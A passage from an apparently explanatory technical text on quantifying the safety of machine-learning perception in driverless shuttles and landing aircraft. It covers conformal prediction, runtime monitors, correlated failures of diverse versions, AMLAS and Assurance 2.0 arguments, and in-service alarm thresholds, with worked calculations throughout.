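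*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) studies software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Later steps crop the image to the detected box, locate the runway's corners and calculate the aircraft's position, so a box that cuts off a corner can make the calculated position wrong. Two detectors scored 97% and 98% on the usual accuracy measure, which only requires the box to overlap the runway well enough. Both scored about 1% on a stricter version that also requires the box to contain the whole runway.

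The researchers calculated a separate margin for each side of the box and divided α equally among the four sides. With α = 0.3, which requires 70% coverage, the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases. The boxes were only 11% to 16% larger in linear size, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels. The strict score rose to between 53% and 57%, and the usual score fell by at most about four points.

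This is a large improvement for a small margin, but a 70% target still allows three boxes in ten to cut off part of the runway. Because each box has four sides to cover, even all 2,315 test images could not support a target above about 99.8%. The guarantee also covers only boxes that the software has matched to a runway, so it doesn't limit how often the detector misses the runway altogether. Some of the test images were synthetic, so coverage on real images alone could be lower.

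### When a valid set is too large to use

A prediction set that includes every possible answer always contains the true one. For example, the shuttle's software could report that each person is between 0 and 50 metres from the shuttle's path, and its coverage would be almost perfect.

Less extreme sets can be just as useless. Suppose the bus brakes whenever the reported interval touches its path, and most people on the pavement stand 1.5 metres away. With a margin of 0.8 metres, the bus drives past them. If raising the coverage from 99% to 99.99% increases the margin to 2 metres, the bus brakes for almost everyone. On a street with 200 such people an hour, that could mean 200 unnecessary stops. *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* describes a similar rule for landing aircraft, which warns the crew if the predicted positions of a ground vehicle intersect the runway,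 and large enough sets would trigger that warning constantly.

The team should therefore set a target for unnecessary stops as well as for misses. "Learn then Test" can check both targets at once. If no setting passes, the team cannot support both targets with its current model and data. Average set size also provides information about the underlying model, since a theoretical result cited in the MLEAP report for EASA links larger average sets to a larger generalisation error.

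Large sets matter less if they are rare and the vehicle has a safe way to respond to them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) lists conformal prediction among the methods that vision-based landing systems can use to discard outputs that are too uncertain. The 99% coverage guarantee no longer applies to the outputs that remain. Suppose the shuttle discards a tenth of its sets because they are too wide, and all of those contain the truth. The misses, 1% of all demands, are all in the remaining 90%, so the miss rate there is 1.1%. If the shuttle discards nine sets in ten, the miss rate could be as high as 10%. The team has to measure the miss rate again on the outputs that the vehicle will act on.

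## Combining test results with runtime monitoring and limits on use

A missed pedestrian does no harm if another part of the vehicle detects the miss in time, but the vehicle may enter conditions that nobody tested. Testing the detector alone does not account for either possibility. Kläs and colleagues combine both with the test result in one calculation. Their example is a component that detects stop signs in camera images on public streets in Germany.

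The failure that matters here is a missed stop sign that the component doesn't flag as doubtful, because the vehicle may then cross the intersection without stopping. The target is a probability of at most 0.002 per stop sign, with a confidence level of 0.9999. The team tests the component on 100,000 images that all show a stop sign. A component exactly at the limit would miss 200 of them on average. By the binomial bound, the team needs to see fewer than 149 misses, since a component at the limit does that well only about once in 10,000 tests. (Each image counts as one demand, so the images should show separate encounters.)

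This is enough if the component has no monitor and never operates outside its domain, and if the test images are perfectly labelled. Kläs and colleagues then drop these assumptions one at a time.

### Use outside the domain

The vehicle might cross the border into France, or Germany might introduce a new design of stop sign. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the domain, so Kläs and colleagues count every such demand as a failure. Let t be the upper bound on the miss probability from the test, and u the share of demands outside the domain. The probability of an unflagged miss is then at most

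t(1 − u) + u

They set u at 0.0005, based on where the fleet has driven and how often signs have changed. To meet the target, t can be at most (0.002 − 0.0005)/0.9995, or about 0.0015, which allows about 106 misses instead of 148.

The value of u rises as streets and signs change, so the test result supports the claim only up to a certain date. The worst-case assumption also makes strict targets hard to meet. If 0.0005 of the shuttle's demands fell outside its domain, those demands alone would amount to five times its limit of 10^-4, however well the detector did in the test.

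### Adding a monitor

A runtime monitor is a separate mechanism that watches the component in use and triggers a safe response when it detects a likely failure. If it flags a share d of the misses inside the domain, the requirement becomes

t(1 − u)(1 − d) + u ≤ 0.002

A component near the limit misses about 200 of the 100,000 signs, and Kläs and colleagues suppose that the monitor flags 85 of these misses, or 42.5%. But the safety case must use a lower bound on d, which is about 0.30 at a confidence level of 0.9999. With this bound, the permitted t rises to 0.0015/(0.9995 × 0.70), or about 0.0021.

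Kläs and colleagues write 1 − u − d instead of the product (1 − u)(1 − d). This slightly overstates the monitor's benefit, because it also subtracts flagged misses for demands outside the domain, and the formula already counts those demands as failures. The error here is about one part in 5,000, but with u at 0.2, the factor would be 0.50 instead of 0.56.

The vehicle can also check its location by GPS. Suppose half of the use outside the domain is driving abroad, and the check detects 99% of that. The check then catches a share g = 0.495 of all use outside the domain, which leaves 0.0005 × 0.505, or about 0.00025. The permitted t rises again, to (0.002 − 0.00025)/0.69965, or about 0.0025.

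### Correcting for wrong labels

Some of the labels will be wrong. Let e be the probability that a real stop sign has the wrong label. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, that the component misses every one of these signs and the test records none of the misses. The true miss probability is then at most t + e, and the whole requirement becomes

(t + e)(1 − u)(1 − d) + u(1 − g) ≤ 0.002

With e at 0.001, the permitted t falls by 0.001 to about 0.0015.

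| Included in the calculation | Permitted test bound t | Misses allowed in 100,000 images (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Test only | 0.0020 | 148 |
| Use outside the domain | 0.0015 | 106 |
| Monitor | 0.0021 | 161 |
| Location check | 0.0025 | 192 |
| Label errors | 0.0015 | 105 |

Each row keeps everything from the rows above it. Label errors cancel all the gains from the monitor and the location check. Without those two measures, and with no use outside the domain, the team would need fewer than 64 misses instead of fewer than 149.

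The formula also applies the monitor's 30% catch rate to the misses that the wrong labels hide. This may be optimistic, because an image that confuses the labellers may confuse the component and the monitor too. If the monitor catches none of the hidden misses, the permitted t is only 0.0011. For the shuttle, a label error rate of 0.001 would be ten times the whole limit, so its engineers would have to get the rate well below 10^-4.

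### How much confidence the combined figure deserves

The calculation uses five quantities: t, u, d, g and e. If each bound holds with a confidence of 0.9999, their joint confidence may be as low as 0.9995, because any of the five may be wrong. To keep 0.9999 for the result, the team can require 0.99998 for each bound. This has little effect on the test itself, where the permitted number of misses falls from 148 to about 144. The requirement is much harder to meet for u, which comes partly from expert judgement, because few experts could defend even 0.9999 confidence in a bound on how often drivers will leave the domain.

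Measuring d gets harder as the component improves. The 200 misses in the example come from a component at the limit, and a component that passes the test will have fewer. If it missed only ten signs and the monitor flagged all ten, the lower bound on d at 0.9999 confidence would be 0.0001^(1/10), or 0.40. A component with so few misses wouldn't need the monitor to meet this target, but the shuttle needs its laser scanner. The shuttle's target is based on the assumption that the scanner catches 99% of the detector's misses. The engineers need 299 misses, all caught by the scanner, to support that figure at 95% confidence. A detector with a pfd of 10^-4 would need about three million demands to miss that many times.

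The engineers can collect misses faster by staging difficult encounters on a test track or by using recordings on which earlier versions of the detector failed. They then have to argue that the scanner would do equally well on the misses that occur in service. That argument is weak if the staged encounters all take place in low sun and the real misses happen in heavy rain.

When there are many misses, the team can test the component and the monitor together and count only unflagged misses, instead of multiplying two separate bounds. In the stop-sign example, with use outside the domain included, the team could accept about 106 unflagged misses. If the monitor flags 42.5% of all misses, the component could miss about 184 signs in total, compared with 161 when the team bounds t and d separately. The joint test allows more misses because the team has to allow for statistical error only once.

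### Why unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect reliably

Many monitors look for inputs that differ from the training data. Kläs and colleagues recommend using them but doubt that a safety case can quantify their effectiveness. A team can measure how often such a monitor raises a false alarm, because it has a representative sample of normal inputs, but it has no such sample of abnormal inputs for measuring the detection rate. It can show that the monitor recognises snow or pictures of animals, but this is little evidence that the monitor would detect a kind of input that nobody thought of. Kläs and colleagues therefore treat these monitors as a last line of defence and leave them out of the calculation.

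A location check is different because engineers can list what it should detect and count how often it succeeds. The same applies to other limits that sensors can measure directly. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) trace the hazards of a self-parking car back to conditions such as fog, rain, lighting and speed, then give each condition numerical boundaries. For example, the thickest of five classes of fog means visibility below 60 metres, and heavy rain means at least 0.77 centimetres an hour.

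They also let a program learn boundaries from simulation results. Under the same limits on fog, lighting and sun angle, one learned rule excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h, while another permits speeds above 56.64 km/h if there is not too much rain. A monitor that followed both rules would sometimes have to accept and reject the same situation, which shows why somebody should review such rules.

Limits on use also depend on other data. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) sketch a claim about a vehicle that drives itself only within the Spanish city of Vitoria and compares the traffic lights it detects with a map. The claim holds only if somebody keeps the map up to date.

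### How well monitors have performed

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tests three kinds of monitor on a network that finds runways in synthetic images. One checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the permitted approach. Another rejects images with unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges. The last looks for unusual values inside the network. Without monitors, the network made an error on 20.2% of images. Together, the three monitors still let through wrong results on 10.5% of images and rejected correct results on 31.1%.

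The monitors removed 48% of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images to do so. Rejecting the same share at random would have removed 41% of the errors. Among the images the monitors accepted, the error rate was still 17.7%. The researchers conclude that the system would be unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

The monitors remained unreliable when the researchers degraded the images. With slight random noise, the image-property monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected nearly every image. With a moderate frosted blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and this monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The monitor inside the network had its worst result there, catching about 6% of the errors, possibly because the noise disturbed the values it relied on.

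Monitors that check rules about how objects should behave over time have produced better results. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes one that caught 29 of 31 perception failures in 100 challenging scenarios and raised no false alarms in normal operation. In one case, a pedestrian close to the vehicle vanished from the detector's output without leaving the monitored area. With only 31 failures, the result supports a detection rate of at least 81% at 95% confidence, and only for failures like those in the chosen scenarios. The researchers attribute the two missed failures to a gap in the specification rather than the monitor, but this makes no difference to a safety case because the vehicle gets no warning either way.

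A rule about vanishing pedestrians also cannot catch a person the detector never reported. *TRIM* (2026), on detection with laser scans, points out that a missed object may leave no candidate detection, so there is no low confidence score for a monitor to flag. Its monitor uses statistics from inside the detector. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) uses a separate, more general vision model to find missed people when the detector's internal values look normal.

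Performance also varies between tasks. *ReAP* (2026) compares seven monitors on robots that fold cloth, stack plates and pick up cubes. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The paper's own method scored 0.71, 0.90 and 0.80 on the three tasks. Another monitor scored 0.89 on the plates but only 0.63 on the cubes. These scores are hard to use in a safety case because a balanced accuracy of 0.80 could mean that the monitor catches 80% of failures and raises false alarms on 20% of successes, or that it catches 60% of failures and never raises a false alarm. The robots also failed in a quarter to a half of their attempts, which gave the researchers far more failures to work with than the shuttle's engineers will have.

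A detected failure counts as caught only if the vehicle still has time to respond, so engineers should count late warnings as misses when they measure d. One of the slower methods in the *ReAP* comparison needed 776 milliseconds of computing, during which a bus at 30 km/h travels 6.5 metres. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends setting a required response and a deadline for every condition that a monitor checks. It also lists ways monitors fail, including stale data, wrong thresholds and too many alerts for anyone to handle.

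### Why separate versions fail together

A developer might add a second detector instead of building a monitor. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of two detectors with different cameras, each of which finds 85% of vehicles. If the detectors fail independently, the probability that both miss a vehicle is 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%. Bloomfield and colleagues add that the developer needs test results showing this independence.

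Suppose that heavy rain affects 10% of encounters. Each detector misses 60% of vehicles in heavy rain and 10% otherwise, which averages 15%. Even if the detectors fail independently within each kind of weather, they both miss a vehicle with probability 0.1 × 0.36 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 4.5%. This is twice the product, because a miss by one detector makes it more likely that the weather is bad. In general,

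P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A and θ_B are the chances that each version fails on a particular demand, and the covariance measures how far the same demands are difficult for both. The effect can be far larger when failures are rare. Suppose one demand in 1,000 is difficult, and each of two detectors misses 10% of people in those demands and nobody in the rest. Each detector then has a pfd of 10^-4. Multiplying the two pfds gives 10^-8, but the detectors fail together with probability 10^-5.

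Engineers had long multiplied failure probabilities for duplicated hardware, where electrically isolated parts wear out more or less independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether this also works for software. They ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, so if failures were independent, two typical versions would fail together about once in two million inputs. They failed together far more often, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Some supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli report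 that other researchers' experiments confirmed the result.

Separate versions can still help. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* (2010), note that even in this experiment, a majority vote among three versions improved reliability considerably on average. It is hard to show how much a particular system has gained. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million executions and run once a second. If the versions are independent, the probability that a majority-vote system fails in an hour is about 10^-8. If they aren't, it could be as high as 10^-2. Testing can't measure very low rates of joint failure. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal it.

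Cost used to be the other objection to writing several versions. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun to experiment with many versions again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. But the same inputs can still be hard for every version. For example, two neural networks trained on the same images may both fail on a costume that appears in none of them.

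### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplication is valid. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail, while channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in a way that matters. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state. Sizewell B had this arrangement, with a computer-based protection system of about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired backup.

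The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, which cannot happen if B is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails whenever A does. So

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × q_B

where p_A is A's pfd and q_B is the probability that B is imperfect. The multiplication is valid because B either has a fault or doesn't, and this is the same for every demand. Knowing that B has a fault therefore doesn't make it more likely that A will fail on the next demand. With a pfd of 10^-3 for A and a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system's pfd is at most 10^-5.

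The result has strict conditions. Perfection means that B always does what it should, so proving that B meets its specification isn't enough if the specification is wrong. A single failure of B in the final tests invalidates the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel. The channels must also share as little as possible, because a common sensor or a common misunderstanding of the requirements can cause both to fail.

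Nobody knows p_A and q_B exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the developers understood the requirements. The assessor believes that p_A is 10^-4 and q_B is 10^-3 if they did, and that the figures are 0.0091 and 0.091 if they didn't. The averages are 10^-3 and 10^-2, as before, but the average of the product is 8.3 × 10^-5, about eight times the product of the averages.

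Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that a common problem makes both channels fail. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × p_A × q_B

They suggest 10^-5 for C, which is also the limit British nuclear guidance recommends for common-cause claims. The bound is then about 2 × 10^-5. Improving the channels further hardly helps. If p_A and q_B were both 10^-4, their product would be 10^-8, but the bound would still be just over 10^-5.

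An alternative by Littlewood and Povyakalo makes no assumptions about how the beliefs about p_A and q_B are linked. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10^-4, and 90% confident that q_B is below 10^-4, can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10^-8. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". It gives a confidence statement and not an average pfd, so there could still be up to a 15% chance that the pfd is above 10^-8, possibly far above it.

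In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure probability is tiny rather than zero. If that probability is at most ε, it adds at most ε to the bound p_A × q_B. The same reasoning works for failure rates. Burns and Littlewood apply it to computers that must finish each calculation before a deadline. These computers have a full-featured channel, which engineers test by measurement, and a reduced channel, whose timing they analyse mathematically.

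### What this means for a monitored network

A monitor can take the place of channel B if it checks something simple. Littlewood and Rushby show that the rate of undetected failures is then at most the main channel's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus a term for anything the two share. Even a 10^-3 probability of imperfection would greatly reduce the risk. False alarms need separate attention because the monitor can cause them by itself. If a false alarm is dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby want either a much lower probability of imperfection, such as 10^-6, or tests showing that even an imperfect monitor rarely raises one.

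A runtime monitor can make an emergency worse, as happened on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled in May 1997. Its monitoring system treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the system reset the equipment and the pilots' displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but its rule was a poor indicator of faulty data, and no proof about the monitor's software would have revealed that.

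Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat the match between a monitor's rule and the real event as a matter of reliability, which varies from one demand to the next. The engineers can't claim that the shuttle's laser scanner is perfect, since they know it misses some people. They might claim that the braking logic behind the scanner is probably perfect, because it only has to stop the shuttle when the scanner reports an object in its path. They still have to measure how many of the detector's misses the scanner catches, including those in heavy rain.

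## Writing the argument, reviewing it and keeping it valid after release

The shuttle's engineers have a failure-free test, an estimate of how many misses the laser scanner catches, and reasons to trust the braking logic. To persuade a regulator, they must turn these into a written argument that presents every number as a claim a reviewer can challenge. They must keep checking the argument after release because the streets and the software will change.

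### The shuttle's argument in outline

The top claim should name the system, its use, its software version and a date for the next review. For the shuttle, the claim could be that version 1 of the driverless bus, on the town's route and within its operational design domain, injures pedestrians at most 10^-6 times per hour, and that the town has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

1. The numerical branch claims that injuries beginning with a missed pedestrian occur at most 5 × 10^-7 times per hour. It rests on four figures.
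   - The detector misses at most one demand in 10,000.
   - There are at most two demands an hour.
   - The scanner catches at least 99% of the misses.
   - At most a quarter of the remaining misses injure someone.
2. A parallel set of claims covers brakes, steering and conventional software, which have the other half of the limit.
3. The branch on practicable risk reduction claims that the team looked for the causes of the remaining errors and fixed those it could fix at reasonable cost. The evidence is the error investigations, the designs the team rejected and its reasons for stopping.

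Each figure in the first branch needs supporting claims. For the detector, these are the four claims about its test data (profile, independence, unseen demands and correct verdicts) and a claim that the tested version is the one on the bus.

A reviewer should also ask whether the list is complete. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) give the example of a test process that is sound if the oracle and procedure are sound and the tested software is the actual software. The conclusion follows only if nothing else could spoil the test, so they add this condition as a "side claim", which needs its own evidence. Without it, the argument can look complete even though somebody has forgotten a problem.

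As in the stop-sign calculation, the doubts about the separate figures add up. Four figures, each at 95% confidence, leave the branch with only 80%. To keep 95% overall, the engineers could require 98.75% for each figure, but the detector would then need about 43,800 failure-free demands instead of 29,956.

### What AMLAS asks for

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages, each with an argument pattern in Goal Structuring Notation.

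1. Scoping: the team takes the component's safety requirements from the hazard analysis of the whole system. The shuttle's limit of 10^-4 enters here.
2. Requirements: the team translates these into terms that suit a trained model, covering both performance and robustness to conditions such as rain or glare, and shows that the translation is valid.
3. Data: the team sets requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. It then produces development data, internal test data and separate verification data.
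4. Learning: the developers train candidate models, choose one and log their reasons.
5. Verification: the team tests the chosen model on data that the developers have not seen, and adds formal proofs where it can.
6. Deployment: the team tests the model on the actual hardware, records its assumptions about the environment and plans how to monitor them.

Statistical evidence belongs mainly in the fifth stage of AMLAS, but following AMLAS does not by itself produce a failure rate. Paterson and colleagues say that verification data need not be balanced or complete and will tend to over-represent difficult cases. The shuttle's team therefore needs another data set, sampled at random from the operational profile, to support its failure-rate claim, and has to specify that set in the third stage.

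Their worked example, a stop-sign detector, also shows how easily a number can lose its meaning between stages. One requirement is for the detector to find a sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it. A detector could meet this even if it missed one sign in 20 in every image of that sign. Another requirement allows a false detection in up to 1% of images. At ten images a second, that could mean 360 false detections an hour, so the effect on safety depends heavily on how the rest of the vehicle filters them. The second stage turns the requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false alarms and badly placed boxes, so it can't be used in a fault tree. The figures are illustrative, and Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise safety metrics among the open questions.

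The team may have to return from the last stage to the first. When hospitals began using an AI system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, the team behind its AMLAS case found a hazard that the design analysis had missed. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. This would have counted as a success in a test that scored only whether the diagnosis was right.

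### Reviewing the argument by trying to defeat it

People who build a safety case want it to succeed, and they tend to read ambiguous evidence in its favour. Assurance 2.0 (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) counters this by including a search for defeaters, which are specific doubts that, if true, would undermine a step of the argument. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as the team having counted images instead of encounters. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a recording of a missed pedestrian.

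The team has to answer each defeater, change the system or the case, or accept the doubt openly as a residual risk. A reviewer may also challenge the answer, and *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how to record several levels of challenge and response. Reviewers can also write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. The search for defeaters ends when the case is "indefeasible", meaning that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. This standard is demanding, and in practice people have to judge when they have reached it.

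One useful check is whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a measure by Kemeny and Oppenheim:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Here e is the evidence and c is the claim. A detector with a pfd of 10^-5 passes the shuttle's test 74% of the time and one just over the limit passes 5% of the time, so the measure is (0.74 − 0.05)/(0.74 + 0.05), or 0.87. If the engineers checked their oracle only against the previous version of the requirements, it would have passed whether or not it handles the new requirements correctly. The measure is then zero, and even a thorough check gives no evidence about the changed parts. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend judging the measure roughly as "low" or "high" instead of calculating it.

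For a statistical claim, a reviewer could start with these doubts.

| Doubt | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| The team changed the pass criterion after seeing a failure | A dated test plan and a log of every run, including abandoned ones |
| The sample was easier than real use | The mix of conditions in the test beside the mix in separate recordings of the route |
| The oracle missed some failures | Its results on recordings with known misses that somebody outside the team added |
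| A good average hides a bad condition | Results and upper bounds for each condition |
| The prior did most of the work | The prior confidence the claim needs, and the track record that supports it |
| The scanner's 99% refers to all pedestrians | Its results on people the detector missed |
| The bus runs a different version | A digital fingerprint of the installed weights, and test encounters repeated on the bus's computer |
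| The route has changed since the test | Dated records of roadworks, new crossings and demand rates |

### Whether to put a number on the whole argument

In the shuttle's safety case, the pfd is part of the claim, and statistical theory connects it to the test. A reviewer might also want to know the probability that the whole argument is right, including the parts that no test measured. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call the first an internal assessment and the second an external one. Hardly anyone objects to internal probabilities in a case like this, but safety engineers disagree strongly about external ones.

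The simplest external methods multiply the confidence in all the subclaims, or add up the doubts and subtract the total from 100%. With 50 subclaims at 99% each, multiplying gives 61% confidence and adding the doubts gives 50%. If an engineer splits each subclaim into two and gives each half 99%, the results fall to 37% and zero, although the evidence may be no weaker. Bloomfield and Rushby used both methods in earlier work but no longer recommend either for general use, because they say the results were always very low and hardly depended on the argument.

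Their new method distinguishes between reasons for having several subclaims. If testing and code analysis address the same concern, a second subclaim should raise confidence. Suppose each has a 90% probability of removing the concern. If the two are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 99%. If nobody knows how they are related, the assessor can still claim 90%, whereas multiplying the two probabilities would have given 81%.

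Other researchers use subjective logic, which replaces a single probability with three numbers for belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. With r favourable and s unfavourable observations, they are usually

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Separate figures for belief, disbelief and uncertainty distinguish a claim with mixed evidence from one with hardly any. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to a whole argument. Every link between a claim and its support gets its own figures, because good evidence may still be weak support for a particular claim. In the worked example, the belief in three items of evidence is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the top claim has a belief of 0.74, disbelief of 0.05 and uncertainty of 0.21. If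 all three items are certain, the belief in the top claim rises only to 0.86, because the researchers gave each link a belief of 0.95.

Supporters of numerical estimates say that engineers can see which weak link weakens the argument most and can repeat the calculation after a change. They also point out that words can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, before which officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, as an argument for numbers. They also acknowledge that numbers can mislead. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

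In the most important published criticism, Graydon and Holloway tested earlier proposals against counterexamples and found that the proposals could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby say that these counterexamples don't affect their new method. That removes known errors in the arithmetic, but the inputs are still opinions, such as the 0.95 for each link in the subjective-logic example, which nobody measured.

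The usual rule for combining sources of evidence also assumes that they are independent, and adds up their observations. If two claims rest on the same 1,000 recordings, the rule counts them as 2,000 and roughly halves the uncertainty, even though there is no new evidence. Herd and colleagues concede that arguments often violate the independence assumption in this way, and that few practitioners use such methods because of the effort and the lack of guidance.

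*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to the most capable general-purpose AI models, reports significant doubt among practitioners about obtaining a reliable absolute figure. The paper calculates one anyway, because comparisons between parts of an argument may still be useful. Counting defeaters avoids probabilities. In the "Baconian" notation that *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes, 18|20 means that the team has resolved 18 of 20 known doubts, but it doesn't show whether the other two are trivial or fatal.

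Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, argue that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement, and they put logic and the search for defeaters first. That order seems right, because a calculated confidence of 0.74 can help a team decide what to improve next, but a regulator who accepted every case above 0.7 would mostly be rewarding teams for optimistic inputs.

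### What operation can confirm or refute

The town cares about injuries, but they are too rare for field data to confirm the claim. Ten shuttles, each driving 12 hours a day, cover 43,800 hours a year. At the limit of 5 × 10^-7 per hour, they would cause 0.022 injuries a year through missed pedestrians, and it would take about 137 years without such an injury to show that they meet the limit. Field data can refute the claim much sooner. A system at the limit would have only about a 2% chance of causing such an injury in its first year, so if one happens, the town should treat it as strong evidence against its numbers rather than wait for a second.

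Missed pedestrians are more common and therefore more informative. Whenever the scanner detects a person and the detector doesn't, the software can save the recording for review. This leaves out anyone both sensors miss, so the team should also label a random sample of ordinary recordings. It should also track the other figures in the argument, such as the demand rate. If a new school raises that rate from two an hour to four, the injury rate doubles even though the detector is as good as before.

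UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, uses measures called safety performance indicators to check whether the claims in a safety case still hold. Each indicator has a threshold and belongs to a particular claim, and crossing the threshold means the claim no longer holds. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as accidents, while leading indicators, such as the number of low-confidence detections, can give earlier warning.

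A small fleet can gain operating experience at low risk. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, observe that a fleet doesn't need assurance for its whole life on the first day. They suggest claiming enough to cover the first few aircraft for the first few months, then using their operating record to justify the next step. One shuttle drives about 1,100 hours in three months. Even if its injury rate were ten times the limit, the chance of an injury in that time would be about 0.5%.

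### Setting the alarm and responding to it

Suppose the town reviews confirmed misses every quarter. Its ten buses meet about 21,900 demands in that time. A detector with a pfd of 10^-5 would miss 0.2 people on average, and one at the limit of 10^-4 would miss 2.2. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of an alarm for different thresholds.

| Misses that trigger the alarm | Chance at a pfd of 10^-5 | Chance at 10^-4 | Chance at 3 × 10^-4 |
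|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 2% | 64% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.15% | 37% | 96% |

Two misses in a quarter is a reasonable threshold. If the detector is as good as the engineers hope, it causes a false alarm in about 1 of every 50 quarters, or an 8% chance each year. It almost always reveals a detector three times over the limit. These figures assume that the team finds every miss. If it finds only half, a detector at the limit triggers the alarm 30% of the time instead of 64%. The town can also look at each miss when it happens.

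The response to an alarm should be written down before the first one occurs, because afterwards there will be pressure to explain the misses away. The town first limits exposure, for example by lowering the buses' speed, bringing back safety drivers or suspending service in the conditions where the misses occurred. The engineers then find out whether the misses have a common cause and which claim in the argument was wrong. If the problem is low sun, excluding it from the permitted conditions may keep the rest of the safety case valid, provided the bus can reliably recognise low sun and stop. If the misses have nothing in common, the claim about the detector itself is probably wrong.

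*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* automates part of this for its detector of traffic cones. A monitor checks windows of ten images and records a violation for each image in which the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. Windows without violations slowly raise the belief in the safety claim, and any violation immediately shifts some belief to disbelief. The researchers departed from Bayes' theorem to get a prompt warning, so the result is an alarm signal and not a probability that the claim is true. They ran the monitor in a simulator, where the position of every cone is known, which isn't the case on the road. They suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, to avoid constant switching back and forth. That may suit retraining decisions but would be a poor rule for missed pedestrians.

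### Updating the evidence for each situation

An alarm on the total count can miss a problem in a rare condition. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, August 2026) instead keeps a separate estimate for every situation, such as rain at night. The method works in four steps.

1. Engineers divide the operational design domain into situations, using features such as weather and lighting.
2. Each situation starts with an estimate of how often the component succeeds, in the belief, disbelief and uncertainty format.
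3. Every new success or failure updates the estimate for the situation in which it happened. If the vehicle is only 80% sure that it was raining, 0.8 of the observation goes to rain and 0.2 to dry weather.
4. The method averages the estimates, weighted by how often each situation occurs, to get an overall figure.

In a synthetic test with eight situations and 5,000 observations, the estimates approached the failure rates the researchers had set. The researchers then applied the method to an object detector, using a public dataset of driving images, and measured how often the detector found people.

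| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

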